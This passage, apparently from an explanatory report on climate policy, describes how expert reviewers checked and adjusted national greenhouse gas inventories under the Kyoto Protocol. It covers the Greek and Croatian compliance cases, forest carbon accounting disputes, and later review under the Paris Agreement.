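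For failures that an adjustment to a number could not fix, the team could list a *question of implementation*, a formal doubt about whether the country had met one of its obligations. These questions also went to the Compliance Committee, which had a facilitative branch to give advice and an enforcement branch to decide whether a country had broken a rule. Members of the enforcement branch served as individuals rather than as delegates, and could decide by a three-quarters majority if they failed to reach consensus.

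### How reviewers replaced a number

Reviewers could adjust an estimate only if it was missing or if the country had departed from the methods agreed for the period. They did not have to prove the figure wrong. If the documentation was too poor to show whether the country had followed those methods, they could start the adjustment procedure for that reason alone, so the burden of proof lay with the country. Reviewers could not penalise a country for leaving out a land-use category if the IPCC had put the method for it only in an appendix, unless the country had reported that category before.

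Under the guidance, reviewers were to keep the replacement simple and change only the faulty part. If the emission factor for cattle was wrong, for example, they kept the country's headcount. Their preferred method was the IPCC's Tier 1 calculation with a default factor. Where that was impossible, they could extend the country's own earlier series or, as a last resort, use an average rate from a group of similar countries. They were not supposed to search for national data that the government had failed to supply.

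A figure produced this way in a few weeks is rough, and it may be wrong in either direction. The parties decided that the country under review should bear that risk. Reviewers therefore multiplied the replacement by a *conservativeness factor*:

M × CF = adjusted estimate

M is the replaced component, or the whole estimate if the reviewers had to redo all of it. CF depends on how uncertain that kind of figure is.

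| Uncertainty of the figure | CF for emissions in the base year | CF for emissions in the commitment period |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| 10 to 30% | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| 30 to 50% | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 50 to 100% | 0.82 | 1.21 |
| Over 100% | 0.73 | 1.37 |

The factors come from the 25th and 75th percentiles of the uncertainty range. The reviewers aimed for a high estimate in a commitment-period year, with roughly a one-in-four chance that true emissions were higher, and a low estimate in the base year, with roughly a one-in-four chance that they were lower. Both choices worked against the country, because a low base-year estimate shrinks its allowance and a high current estimate uses up more of it. For carbon taken up by forests, the two columns of factors swap.

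Suppose the country with the hypothetical herd of 2 million cattle claims that each animal emitted 65 kg of methane in the base year but only 55 kg in 2008, and cannot document either figure. The reviewers replace both with a default, again taken to be 60 kg. The factors for methane from cattle are 0.89 and 1.12.

*Illustration: tonnes of methane from an unchanged herd*

| | Base year | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
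| Country's own estimate | 130,000 | 110,000 |
| Default factor alone | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Default factor with CF | 106,800 | 134,400 |

The country had claimed a fall of 15%. The default shows no change, and the adjusted figures show a rise of 26%. An adjustment could never improve a country's position, so if the country had reported 70 kg for 2008, the team would have kept that figure, because the calculated 67.2 kg would have lowered its reported emissions.

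The figure of 134,400 tonnes is admittedly a worse estimate of the cattle's emissions than 120,000, but the upward bias gave the government a strong reason to submit a defensible number of its own before the deadline. A fair objection is that the penalty was largest where the science was weakest. When reviewers replaced a power station's emission factor, the commitment-period factor added 2% for carbon dioxide and 37% for nitrous oxide, even if the compiler had made the same mistake in both cases. Reviewers could depart from the table if the result was overly conservative, provided they explained why.

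That discretion made it harder to treat countries alike. In the UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008), the committee was already worried about inconsistent reviews and a shortage of experts, and warned that these problems might seriously compromise the whole process. By then the secretariat had sent the committee 36 initial reviews, two of which, on Greece and Canada, contained questions of implementation.

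### Greece: who would make the next inventory?

The team in Athens found that Greece had probably overestimated its base-year emissions in six categories, including carbon dioxide from lignite burned for electricity, and had probably underestimated them in eight. It asked for revised estimates, but the Greek authorities sent only further information and no new figures. The team then calculated six downward adjustments, all in the energy sector. The underestimates stayed in the inventory because correcting them would have raised Greece's allowance.

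Greece then missed the deadline for accepting or rejecting the adjustments, which counted as acceptance under the rules. Its base-year total fell by 3.7%, from 111.05 to 106.99 million tonnes. Greece was allowed 125% of its base-year emissions under the European Union's internal division of its Kyoto target, so every tonne removed from the base year cut its five-year allowance by 6.25 tonnes (1.25 × 5). That allowance, known as the assigned amount, fell from 694.1 to 668.7 million tonnes.

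The lower allowance mattered because Greece's emissions were already close to the original limit. Its reported emissions for 2004 were about 1.2 million tonnes below the yearly average permitted by the original allowance, and 3.9 million tonnes above the average permitted by the new one. The second comparison may somewhat overstate the excess, because the team did not adjust the 2004 figure, which may have contained some of the same errors.

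The enforcement branch, which had no part in any of this, became involved because the technical work on the inventory was moving to the environment ministry. The National Observatory of Athens had compiled the inventory under a contract that ended in 2007. Paul Filliger, the team's Swiss member, later told the branch that the initial report described the system "as it was until this week" (Filliger, 2008, *National System Greece*, slides). The reviewers asked how the observatory would pass on its knowledge and requested a meeting with the staff who were taking over. The government replied that it was in a transitional period and would supply the information afterwards, and the meeting did not take place.

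The Protocol required each developed country to have a *national system* of institutions, staff and procedures for preparing inventories. The reviewers could not confirm that Greece's system would keep working through the handover, so they listed a question of implementation, which the Compliance Committee received on 31 December 2007. A country without a working national system could not use the Protocol's carbon markets, so the Committee's enforcement branch followed an expedited procedure. It called in four experts, two of them from the original review team, and held a two-day hearing in March 2008.

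According to the government's further defence (Greece, 2008), Greece's deputy environment minister attended in person. The delegation described new arrangements, and the branch acknowledged progress. But the ministry had by then contracted part of the technical work to another body, the second handover in about a year. The inventory for 2005, due in April 2007, had arrived in late November. On 6 March the branch found Greece in non-compliance.

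Greece submitted its next inventory on time in April, but the branch held that meeting the deadline did not by itself show that the system was working. It confirmed its finding on 17 April by eight votes to one, according to UNFCCC's *Final Decision* (2008). The single vote against did not stop the decision, although one objection could have blocked a decision in the treaty bodies.

The branch declared Greece non-compliant and gave it three months to produce a plan for keeping the system running through future transitions. It also suspended Greece from the Protocol's three market mechanisms, which covered credits from projects in other developed countries, credits from projects in developing countries, and trade in assigned amounts. The ruling was the first of its kind since the Protocol entered into force in 2005, and Reuters' *Greece suspended from UN Kyoto carbon trading* called the punishment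 unprecedented.

To regain its eligibility, Greece needed a second visit from reviewers and an inventory produced by the new system. In October the branch found Greece's first plan inadequate and asked for another. That month's review was much more favourable. UNFCCC's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2008) recounts that the reviewers had met the relevant staff and found the transfer of data complete. The new contractor had a five-year contract, ministry staff would stay involved throughout, alternates would cover for people who left, and the ministry would keep its own archive. The branch restored Greece's eligibility by consensus on 13 November, nearly seven months after suspending it.

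The branch objected that nobody could show who would produce Greece's next emission figures, or whether they would know how. This matters because recalculating a series back to 1990 requires people who have the old files and understand them. The branch never ruled that a Greek figure was false. The suspension was a fairly mild sanction, since it covered seven months of a five-year period. Greece also lost 25.4 million tonnes through the adjustments, without any hearing, and that may well have mattered more.

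### Croatia: an exception made under the wrong treaty

Croatia's dispute was about an addition to its 1990 emissions that no inventory method had produced. In 2006, COP decision 7/CP.12 allowed Croatia to add 3.5 million tonnes because power stations elsewhere in the former Yugoslavia had supplied it with electricity. The COP acted under Article 4.6 of the Convention, which grants some flexibility to countries leaving central planning.

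Croatia then used the higher figure as its base-year emissions under the Kyoto Protocol. Its Annex B percentage was 95, so the addition increased its allowance by 3.5 × 0.95 × 5, or 16.6 million tonnes, over the five-year period. The review team concluded that this breached the Protocol's rules for calculating assigned amounts. The branch's decision to take the case, published by UNFCCC, shows that the team objected to the addition itself, not to Croatia's measurements.

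In its appeal papers, which UNFCCC circulated, Croatia made a serious case for being treated like Bulgaria, Romania, Poland, Hungary and Slovenia. It argued that the COP had granted those five countries flexibility on the same grounds, and that they had been able to use it under the Protocol.

One reason is in the text of the decision, which granted the tonnes "for implementation of its commitments under Article 4, paragraph 2, of the Convention" and did not extend them to the Protocol. The Protocol also had its own clause for countries in transition, Article 3.5. It kept the historical base years that the COP had agreed in 1996, such as Poland's 1988, and let other countries in transition propose a year other than 1990, subject to the consent of the CMP, the Protocol's own treaty body. A country that uses 1988 still has to estimate its emissions in that year by the agreed method, and reviewers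 can check the result. Croatia kept 1990 and added a quantity that governments had negotiated, which reviewers could not check by recalculating it.

On 26 November 2009 the enforcement branch confirmed that Croatia was not in compliance, suspended it from the market mechanisms, and required a plan to address the calculation of its assigned amount, according to UNFCCC's *Appeal by Croatia against a final decision of the enforcement branch* (2010). Croatia appealed to the CMP in January 2010 but withdrew before the parties ruled, according to UNFCCC's *Withdrawal by Croatia of its appeal against a final decision* (2011). The branch did not restore Croatia's eligibility until February 2012, more than two years after suspending it, based on the dates in The Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Croatia under the Kyoto Protocol*. Ordinary reviews continued during the suspension,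 and UNFCCC reported that a review team adjusted several of Croatia's agriculture estimates in the 2010 round.

This outcome is somewhat formalistic, since largely the same governments could have granted Croatia its tonnes under both treaties in 2006. But the two treaties attached very different consequences to the number. The Convention only asked developed countries to aim to return to earlier emission levels, so adding to Croatia's starting point had little effect on the others. Under the Protocol, the same 3.5 million tonnes became an allowance that Croatia could sell. It seems reasonable to require governments to say openly when they intend to grant such an allowance.

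The parties could therefore make political exceptions to the agreed calculation, but only through the body that governed the treaty in question. The reviewers and the branch would not apply an exception made under one treaty to the other. By the end of 2012, the branch had received questions about five more countries.

### Review without penalties under the Paris Agreement

Under the Paris Agreement, countries include their inventories in *biennial transparency reports*, and teams of experts still review them. The teams check whether the information follows the common reporting rules, consider the country's progress towards its climate pledge, and identify areas for improvement, according to Transparency Partnership's *The Technical Expert Review (TER)* (2026). Governments also question each other about their progress, first online and then in session, as Icmeli describes in *Transparency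 Outlook*.

The reviewers cannot replace a country's estimate with their own. Article 15 of the Agreement sets up a committee to promote compliance, but the committee must be facilitative, "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It can consider significant and persistent inconsistencies in a country's report only if that country consents. Under this rule, Greece and Croatia could each have declined to take part.

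In the first half of 2025 the secretariat completed 29 of the first reviews with 225 experts, and review teams visited the country in 25 cases, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Technical reviews advance climate transparency, reporting capacity*. After the first 50 reviews, more than 30 others were scheduled for the first half of 2026. The programme relied partly on extra money from governments and other partners. In May 2026 the lead reviewers discussed the resources needed for voluntary reviews of what countries report on adapting to climate change (UNFCCC 2026), so the shortage that worried the Compliance Committee in 2008 probably persists.

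The difficulties reviewers have reported come largely from the variety of the material. Every team dealt with the same kind of target under Kyoto, but now each country defines its own pledge, and countries differ widely in how they report and how much technical capacity they have. According to UNFCCC's *Lead reviewers strengthen guidance for transparency report reviews*, 87 experts at the May meeting agreed on guidance for eight substantive issues that had come up in the 2025 and 2026 reviews. *Successful practices and approaches used for BTR reviews*, by Jean, Góis and Bubniene, lists changes the secretariat has made to the process, including clearer handling of reports that countries resubmit halfway through and more translation of preparatory material.

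Greece lost access to carbon trading because of doubts about whether its staff could keep an inventory going. Under the Paris Agreement, reviewers with the same doubts would list the areas where the country needs help. For example, reviewers examined Lebanon's first report in March 2026, and UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert review of the first biennial transparency report* lists their results and the capacity-building needs that they and the Lebanese government identified.

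This is a sensible way to treat a small inventory office preparing its first report under the new rules, and harsher treatment might persuade some governments to stop reporting. Kyoto's penalties could not stop a country from leaving, either. Canada announced its withdrawal in December 2011 and so avoided any ruling on whether it had met its target. The Paris arrangement is weak when a government can correct a figure but prefers not to. If a Paris review examined Greece's 1990 emissions today, the experts could identify the six overestimates in a public report, but the extra 4 million tonnes would stay in the baseline until Greece chose to remove them.

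## Forests: questions the scientists handed back

A Kyoto reviewer who doubted a figure for lignite or cattle could recalculate it, because everyone agreed on what the figure was meant to measure. Forests were harder because the treaties deal with emissions and removals caused by people, and a growing tree takes up carbon for several reasons at once, only some of which depend on what its owner does.

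Grassi, House and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling global-model estimates and country reporting of anthropogenic forest CO2 sinks*, sort these reasons into three groups. *Direct* human effects include planting, felling and thinning. *Indirect* human effects come from broader changes people have made to the environment. For example, extra carbon dioxide and nitrogen pollution fertilise trees, and warming lengthens the growing season. *Natural* effects include variation in the weather and ordinary fires and storms. A forest's age is a further complication, because a forest planted in 1960 was still adding wood in 2008, whatever its owner had done since the Kyoto conference.

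Two IPCC estimates for the 1990s put the net uptake of carbon dioxide by land at roughly 5 and 8 billion tonnes a year, each with an error margin of at least half its value. According to a US National Academies workshop report, natural uptake can vary by more than 7 billion tonnes from one year to the next, which is large compared with the yearly cuts promised at Kyoto. A country with big forests might therefore meet its target by doing nothing, or miss it because of one bad fire season.

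### What governments asked for at Marrakesh

The Protocol had already included forests in countries' emissions accounts. Article 3.3 required countries to count the carbon from land that people had forested or cleared since 1990. Article 3.4 let them choose to count other activities, such as forest management. In the Marrakesh Accords of November 2001, the package of decisions that made the Protocol workable, the COP asked the IPCC for help with the details.

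The IPCC divided the request into three tasks. The first was to write good practice guidance for land use. The second was to define the "degradation" of forests and the "devegetation" of other land. The third, which became known as *factoring out*, was to develop "practicable methodologies" for separating direct human effects from indirect effects, natural effects and the effects of past forestry.

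The governments had already agreed on the principle behind factoring out. Their draft rules said that accounting should exclude removals due to elevated carbon dioxide, nitrogen deposition and the age of forests, but nobody could apply this rule until scientists found a way to measure those removals. The IPCC began work before the formal request. According to IPCC (2001), the report of a planning meeting that August, 37 experts started from a draft decision that the parties had reached in July.

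### Guidance accepted, definitions left blank

The two reports went through the usual reviews. The second review drew about 4,000 comments, according to the IPCC's record of the authors' meeting in Sydney. The Panel accepted the land-use guidance in Vienna in November 2003. According to the IPCC, the guidance explains how to classify land, sample forests, check the results and add the information that Kyoto required. SBSTA welcomed the report on 9 December. The COP then told developed countries they "should" use it for inventories due from 2005, and the Kyoto parties later required it for the first commitment period.

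Governments worried that a country could choose to count the forests that were gaining carbon and leave out those that were losing it. If degradation had a definition, they could require countries to count it. *IPCC Report on Definitions and Methodological Options to Inventory Emissions* (Karjalainen, Richards and colleagues, 2003) reviewed nearly 50 published definitions of degradation but found only three of devegetation. None suited the Protocol, because they either lacked a measurable threshold or did not describe changes in carbon. One definition depended on a forest's "potential supply of benefits", so closing a forest to visitors could have counted as degradation even if the forest lost no carbon.

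Karjalainen and colleagues also tried the definitions on invented cases. In one, livestock graze an open forest so heavily that no seedlings survive and the older trees lose bark. Most people would call that forest degraded, but a definition based on carbon might miss it, because the canopy looks the same in satellite images and the carbon in the standing trees has not yet changed.

They ended up with a formula that would define degradation as a loss of at least Y% of a forest's carbon since time T, caused directly by people and lasting at least X years, that did not amount to deforestation. They left governments to set X, Y and T and to decide whether to count other forest values besides carbon. Suppose loggers remove a fifth of a forest's carbon and the trees replace it in 15 years. The forest counts as degraded if Y and X are both 10, but not if Y is 30 or X is 20, and fieldwork cannot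 show which numbers are right.

SBSTA was still considering the subject when the secretariat issued UNFCCC's *Definitions and methodological options relating to degradation of forests* (2004), but the Kyoto parties did not fill in the numbers. The definitions they carried over into the second commitment period, listed in the IPCC's supplement on Kyoto land-use methods, cover deforestation, forest management and revegetation, but neither degradation nor devegetation. The parties instead required countries to count forest management in the second period. This removed much of the original worry, because a country could no longer leave out its managed forests to avoid counting their carbon losses.

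### Why the IPCC would not factor out

An IPCC expert meeting in September 2002 concluded that any method would first need an assessment of the science (Pipatti, Buendia and colleagues, 2002, *IPCC Expert Group Meeting on Factoring Out Direct Human-Induced Changes in Carbon*). The Panel therefore brought 32 carbon-cycle specialists from 19 countries to Geneva in July 2003. Their report, *IPCC Meeting on Current Scientific Understanding of the Processes Affecting Terrestrial Carbon* (Schimel and Manning, 2003), compares four cases to show the difficulty. The numbers below are invented.

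*Illustration: carbon gained by a hectare of forest, in tonnes*

| | Air and climate unaltered by people | Air and climate as they are now |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanaged forest | A: 0 | B: 1 |
| Managed forest | C: 2 | D: 4 |

Read strictly, the Marrakesh request was for C − A, the effect of management in an unaltered world, which is 2 tonnes in this example. But every forest now grows in altered air, so foresters can compare only D with B, which gives 3 tonnes. The extra tonne arises because the managed trees in this example respond more strongly to the added carbon dioxide. Management and pollution produced that tonne together, so it is unclear how to divide it between them.

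Even comparing D with B is often hard. Researchers can manage one plot and leave a similar one alone, but past ploughing or felling may have left the two with different soils. For a newly planted forest, the untreated plot has no trees. Researchers also learn little from small plots about fires and insect outbreaks, which spread across whole landscapes.

The specialists concluded that science could not currently provide a practicable method "for any broad range" of activities and circumstances. They were more hopeful about planting and clearing, where the direct effect is often so large that other effects hardly matter. Forests that stay forests were the main difficulty. Schimel and Manning expected that attributing changes in carbon to their causes for a whole country would take at least one to two decades and heavy investment.

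The Panel's chairman gave other reasons for declining in IPCC's *Note on the Development and Proposal for Further Action on Factoring Out* (2003). The committee handling the matter thought that a partial method would not answer the request and would strain the IPCC's resources. It also thought the work would be difficult to do in a "non-policy prescriptive way". Some members of the bureau in charge of inventories wanted to write a report on the existing techniques, with their costs and limits, while others feared that this would exceed their mandate and look divisive. The IPCC therefore declined partly because of a finding about forests and partly because of a view of what it ought to be doing.

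In December the IPCC gave SBSTA the Geneva report as "supporting material" and said in its statement to the meeting that the report had not been through formal IPCC review (IPCC 2003). Article 5.2 of the Protocol required methods that the IPCC had accepted, and it had accepted none for factoring out, so the parties had no method to agree upon.

### What governments used instead

The negotiators had prepared for this at Marrakesh by limiting how much credit each country could earn from forest management. According to a footnote to what became decision 16/CMP.1, they were guided by an 85% discount for the removals they wanted to exclude and a cap of 3%, and they also considered national circumstances. Russia's circumstances evidently mattered a lot, because its limit rose at Marrakesh from 17.63 to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. Under the outline in UNFCCC (2004), countries then only had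 to state in their reports whether they had factored out indirect and natural effects.

For the second period the parties found a neater device, a *reference level*. Each country projected how much carbon its managed forests would take up under existing policies, and counted only the difference:

Credit = actual removals − projected removals

If a government projects removals of 50 million tonnes and its forests take up 53 million, it is credited with 3 million. Growth due to age or extra carbon dioxide appears in both figures, so most of it cancels and nobody has to measure it separately. The weak point is the projection, because a government that assumes low growth or plans heavy felling sets a figure that is easier to exceed. Critics such as the Third World Network, an organisation that campaigns on behalf of developing countries, have argued that Kyoto's land rules contain loopholes that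 let emissions go uncounted.

### Managed land

Discounts and reference levels are *accounting* rules, which determine how much of a reported figure counts towards a target. Inventory compilers still had to report that figure, for which the IPCC uses the *managed land proxy*. This treats all emissions and removals on managed land as caused by people, and leaves those on unmanaged land unreported. The 2006 Guidelines define managed land broadly, as land where people have intervened for production, ecological or social purposes. This includes timber plantations and can include nature reserves where rangers put out fires.

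Each government decides which of its land is managed. Many governments include their whole territory.

The practical case for the proxy is good. Forest surveyors measure the width of trunks, but they can't tell from it how much of the growth is due to fertilisation by carbon dioxide. Compilers can check a total against repeated surveys, but inventory experts who met in 2024 doubted that countries could verify separate figures for direct and indirect effects. The proxy also requires countries to report losses, including those from fires, on the same land where they report gains.

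It does give the boundary a great deal of influence, though. Suppose a country has the following flows of carbon dioxide in a year.

*Illustration: an invented country, in millions of tonnes of CO2*

| Flow | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | +100 |
| Clearing of forest | +20 |
| Regrowth after felling | −30 |
| Extra growth from indirect effects, forests in use | −80 |
| Extra growth from indirect effects, remote forests | −40 |

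The government's inventory shows net emissions of 10 million tonnes if it treats the remote forests as unmanaged, and net removals of 30 million if it declares them managed, though the forests are the same in both cases. A government therefore has an incentive to classify remote forests as managed while they take up carbon, and as unmanaged once they start to burn.

Inventories also capture indirect effects unevenly. A Tier 1 default growth rate may rest on measurements several decades old and so miss much of the recent fertilisation, which repeated national surveys pick up. Grassi and colleagues found that most developed countries' inventories captured recent indirect effects at least partly, but those of Australia, Canada, Japan and a few European countries mostly did not. Two countries with identical forests might therefore report different removals while both following good practice.

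The proxy also assumes that natural effects average out over time, which is doubtful where fire seasons are getting worse. Compilers may now separate out natural disturbances after reporting the total. Governments disputed this option in 2019, along with the treatment of flooded land.

### A gap of six billion tonnes

Global carbon models use a different boundary for human activity. *Bookkeeping models* track land that people clear, plant or log, and apply fixed rates of growth and decay. Because the rates are fixed, these models count only direct effects and largely leave out fertilisation and climate change. *Vegetation models* simulate how plants respond to the changing air and climate. Scientists who draw up the global carbon budget treat most of that response as a natural sink.

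For the invented country, a bookkeeping model would give human-caused emissions of 90 million tonnes (100 + 20 − 30), while the inventory gives 10 million or less. Worldwide estimates differ in the same way. The IPCC's *Agriculture, Forestry, and Other Land Uses (AFOLU)*, a chapter of the Sixth Assessment Report, put net emissions from land for 2010 to 2019 at 5.9 billion tonnes a year using bookkeeping models, and at zero to 0.8 billion using national inventories or figures reported to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

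Grassi and colleagues had estimated the gap at about 4 billion tonnes a year for 2005 to 2014. In 2021, Grassi and another team put it at about 5.5 billion. *IPCC Expert Meeting on Reconciling Anthropogenic Land Use Emissions* (Enoki, Hayat and colleagues, 2024) gives 6 to 7 billion, or around 15% of global carbon dioxide emissions.

To find out how much of the gap was a matter of definition, Grassi and colleagues in 2018 rearranged the models' output to resemble an inventory. They took the direct effects from a bookkeeping model. They then added the response to the changing air and climate from nine vegetation models, but only for *secondary* forests, those that people have disturbed in the past, which stood in for managed land. For the invented country, this means adding the 80 million tonnes of extra growth in used forests to the bookkeeping result:

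90 − 80 = 10

The inventory shows this when the remote forests are left out. Applied worldwide, the procedure explained about 3.2 billion tonnes of the 4-billion-tonne gap. It depends on assumptions that can be only roughly true, such as that old and disturbed forests respond equally to extra carbon dioxide, and the data for developing countries were weaker. The reconciliation shows that most of the gap would persist even if everyone measured perfectly. It does not show that every inventory is accurate, because the remaining 0.8 billion tonnes may include errors on either side.

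Neither definition changes what reaches the atmosphere, and each serves its purpose well enough, but mixing them causes errors. The pathways that scientists use to work out when the world must reach net zero come from models, while countries set and track most of their pledges with inventories. Comparing the two makes countries look closer to the pathways than they are. When Grassi's team translated the pathways into inventory terms in 2021, the total the world could emit before reaching net zero, while limiting warming to between 1.5 and 2 °C, fell by 120 to 192 billion tonnes. The net-zero date also came earlier, although the physical cuts required stayed the same.

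Net zero means something different in each system. In the models, warming caused by carbon dioxide roughly stops once direct emissions and direct removals balance, because the calculation already includes the uptake by fertilised forests. A country that uses this uptake to cancel its fossil emissions counts it a second time. Enoki and colleagues warn that a country may therefore appear climate neutral while still emitting large amounts of fossil carbon dioxide.

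The meeting they describe brought together more than 110 modellers, satellite specialists and inventory compilers, many of whom had never worked with the other groups. Participants favoured translating model results into inventory terms and publishing both versions. Models are easier to change than inventory methods, which the IPCC can revise only when the parties ask. Participants also wanted countries to publish the definition, area and, if possible, maps of their managed land. One remarked that they should have held the meeting 15 years earlier. By then, the two decades that Schimel and Manning had mentioned were over, and ordinary forest surveys still could not separate the direct from the indirect effects.

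Climate Analytics' *Addressing challenges in the land sector under the Paris Agreement* proposes the simpler approach of setting separate targets for cutting emissions and for storing carbon in land. This would stop removals from hiding fossil emissions, though it would not settle which removals are human-caused. It would affect most countries, since 118 of the 143 pledges counted by Rural 21, a journal on rural development, include measures on land.

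### Who gets the carbon in a wooden house?

When loggers fell a tree, part of its carbon may stay in a roof beam for a century. The Revised 1996 Guidelines allowed compilers to assume that all the carbon enters the air in the year the tree is felled, on the reasoning that new wood products replace old ones. This assumption overstates emissions if the world's stock of wooden goods is growing. Correcting the error is fairly easy within one country but harder when wood is traded between countries.

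Suppose an exporter fells trees containing 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and ships all the timber to an importer, where 1 million tonnes' worth rots or burns within the year.

*Illustration: net emissions in the first year, in millions of tonnes of CO2*

| Approach | Exporter | Importer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate emission: all carbon counts at felling | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Stock change: each country counts the wood it holds | 10 | −9 | 1 |
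| Production: the grower counts its wood wherever it goes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Atmospheric flow: each country counts what rots or burns there | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last three approaches count the same effect on the atmosphere but assign it to different countries, and each gives some country a reason to prefer it. Under the stock-change approach, the importer gains a credit of 9 million tonnes for building with imported wood. Under the atmospheric-flow approach, the exporter can fell its forest and report no emissions.

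The IPCC put its methods for harvested wood in an appendix to the 2003 guidance, which it used for methods not yet ready to be full guidance. SBSTA welcomed the main report but only "took note" of the appendix the same day. A year later, SBSTA put off choosing an approach until November 2005 and asked developed countries for data. The 2006 Guidelines then provided methods for the competing approaches without recommending one.

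Governments chose at Durban in 2011. For the second Kyoto period they adopted a version of the production approach, in which a country counts products made from its own trees, including exports, and ignores imported wood. They also fixed default half-lives of 35 years for sawn wood, 25 for panels and 2 for paper. The share of carbon left after t years, with a half-life of h, is:

Share remaining = 2^(−t/h)

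The estimated half-lives imply that after ten years 82% of the carbon in sawn wood remains, along with 76% in panels and 3% in paper. Better data could improve these estimates, but the production approach, which credits the grower, is a negotiated compromise over trade. Under the Paris rules, countries may use another approach if they also report the production approach's result.

### Did the experts keep to their role?

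On harvested wood and degradation, the experts worked out what each choice would involve and left the decision to governments. On factoring out, they refused to supply a method they could not defend, although governments had already written a rule that depended on one.

Scholars who have studied these negotiations are less willing to separate the two jobs. *Revisiting the politics of expertise in light of the Kyoto negotiations* (Lövbrand 2009) traces how states struggled over the meaning of a carbon "sink", and how authority over knowledge became authority over decisions. *Biotic Carbon Sequestration and the Kyoto Protocol* (Fogel 2005) treats the IPCC as a *boundary organisation*, a body that works between science and politics and must keep renegotiating the boundary between them. Ian Fry, who negotiated for Tuvalu for many years, stated his view in the title of his thesis, *Conflicted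 forestry scientists and climate change negotiators*.

The 2003 records give this reading some support. Three members of the UNFCCC secretariat helped prepare the IPCC's report on degradation. Audun Rosland of Norway belonged to the IPCC's inventory bureau and, in December, co-chaired the SBSTA group that negotiated on harvested wood. Some overlap was probably unavoidable because few people understood forest accounting at the time. Nothing in these documents suggests that anyone altered a number to suit a government.

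The managed land proxy is by far the best evidence for Lövbrand's and Fogel's view. At Marrakesh in 2001, governments said that accounting should exclude forest growth caused by extra carbon dioxide, but under the proxy most inventories include it. Kyoto's ceilings and reference levels kept most of this growth from counting towards targets. Under the Paris Agreement, each country chooses how to account for its own pledge, so it can count the inventory figure directly towards its target. The IPCC adopted the proxy as a practical substitute for a measurement nobody could make, and governments agreed to the guidelines that contain it. Many countries now count this growth as climate progress, though the parties never separately decided to include it.

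## The 2006 Guidelines: from scientific acceptance to a duty on every country

Most of the world now has to use the 2006 Guidelines, which define managed land broadly, but they took years to become compulsory. The IPCC accepted them in 2006. Developed countries had to apply them from 2015, and the other parties to the Paris Agreement had to do so from their first transparency reports, due by the end of 2024.

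In the table below, the lag for the three oldest reports ends in 2008, the first year of the Kyoto accounts, for which the agreed methods were mandatory.

*From acceptance to duty, in calendar years*

| Methodology report | Accepted by the IPCC | Compulsory use | Lag | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised 1996 Guidelines | 1996 | Kyoto accounts from 2008 | 12 | Replaced by the 2006 Guidelines for Paris reports |
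| Good Practice Guidance | 2000 | Kyoto accounts from 2008 | 8 | Replaced, as above |
| Land-use guidance | 2003 | Kyoto accounts from 2008 | 5 | Replaced, as above |
| 2006 Guidelines, developed countries | 2006 | Inventories due in April 2015 | 9 | Compulsory |
| 2006 Guidelines, all Paris parties | 2006 | Reports due by December 2024 | 18 | Compulsory |
| Wetlands Supplement | 2013 | None | 13 so far | Encouraged |
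| 2019 Refinement | 2019 | None | 7 so far | Not compulsory |

The table leaves out the IPCC's other supplement of 2013, on land use under Kyoto, which served only the second Kyoto period.

The lags seem to depend more on when the next round of duties began than on how long governments needed to study each report. Every compulsory date is the start of a new round: the first Kyoto period, the revised annual reports of developed countries, or the first Paris reports. The land-use guidance had the shortest wait mainly because the IPCC finished it closest to the start of the next round.

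### Why developed countries started in 2015

SBSTA, the subsidiary body that negotiates technical matters, discussed the Guidelines in 2007 and postponed further consideration until the middle of 2009 (UNFCCC, 2007). It had already noticed that the Guidelines raised questions about how countries should report their results, and that developing countries in particular would need help to use them. By 2010, the delegates wanted revised reporting rules "for regular use starting in 2015" (UNFCCC, 2010).

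Much of the work in between was on the reporting tables. Developed countries enter their estimates in a common set of tables, so that a reviewer can find methane from cattle on the same line for Norway and Spain. The 2006 Guidelines had rearranged the categories and added gases, so the old tables no longer fitted. According to UNFCCC slides on their views, countries wanted to build the new tables on the existing template. The IPCC treats farming and other land use as one sector, but the parties kept them apart, and the Paris rules still list agriculture separately from land use and forestry.

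The new tables required new software, so the secretariat planned to build them into the reporting program, let countries try it out, have SBSTA consider their experience, and only then ask the COP for a decision, according to UNFCCC. In decision 15/CP.17, made at Durban in 2011, the parties wrote that developed countries "shall use" the 2006 Guidelines but left the reporting rules open to revision after the trial. They asked SBSTA to start reviewing the results at its thirty-eighth session and set a deadline of the 2013 COP for a final text, according to the extracts in IPCC (2013).

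That text, decision 24/CP.19, required developed countries to use the new rules for inventories due on 15 April 2015, provided that the secretariat had delivered the upgraded software, which was due by June 2014. If the software came late, countries could submit their tables late by the same amount of time. The project was short of funds, and the parties also invited governments to contribute extra money to finish it, as UNFCCC records. The IPCC had finished its scientific work seven years before the decision.

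The Kyoto timetable probably also mattered. Each inventory's data ends two years before the year it is due, so the inventory due in April 2014 ended with 2012, the last year of the first Kyoto period, and the one due in April 2015 was the first to go beyond that period. Adopting the 2006 Guidelines then let every country finish its first-period accounts with the old methods. An earlier change would have forced compilers to keep two sets of accounts.

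Some of the nine years were useful, because a compiler who adopts new methods has to recalculate the whole series. For the 2015 inventory, that meant 24 years of estimates, from 1990 to 2013. But SBSTA set the subject aside for about two years after discussing it in 2007, and that pause seems to have done little to improve the tables or the software.

### Which guidelines for developing countries?

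The Paris Agreement extended the duty to report to every party but left the choice of guidelines to its treaty body, the CMA. Two months before the Katowice conference of December 2018, the officials chairing the talks still listed that choice as unresolved. UNFCCC's *Joint reflections note by the presiding officers* (2018) includes the question of whether developing countries that need flexibility might move gradually to the most recent guidelines, with help.

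The disagreement went well beyond methods, to whether all countries should follow the same rules. The options in the note included a single set of rules for all countries, separate sets for developed and developing countries, and a mix of the two. On inventories, one proposal would have let all countries keep following the Convention's existing rules. Another bracketed sentence would have guaranteed that reporting was never more onerous for developing countries than for developed ones. By contrast, other proposals would have limited flexibility to the least developed countries and small island states, or ended it after a certain number of reports.

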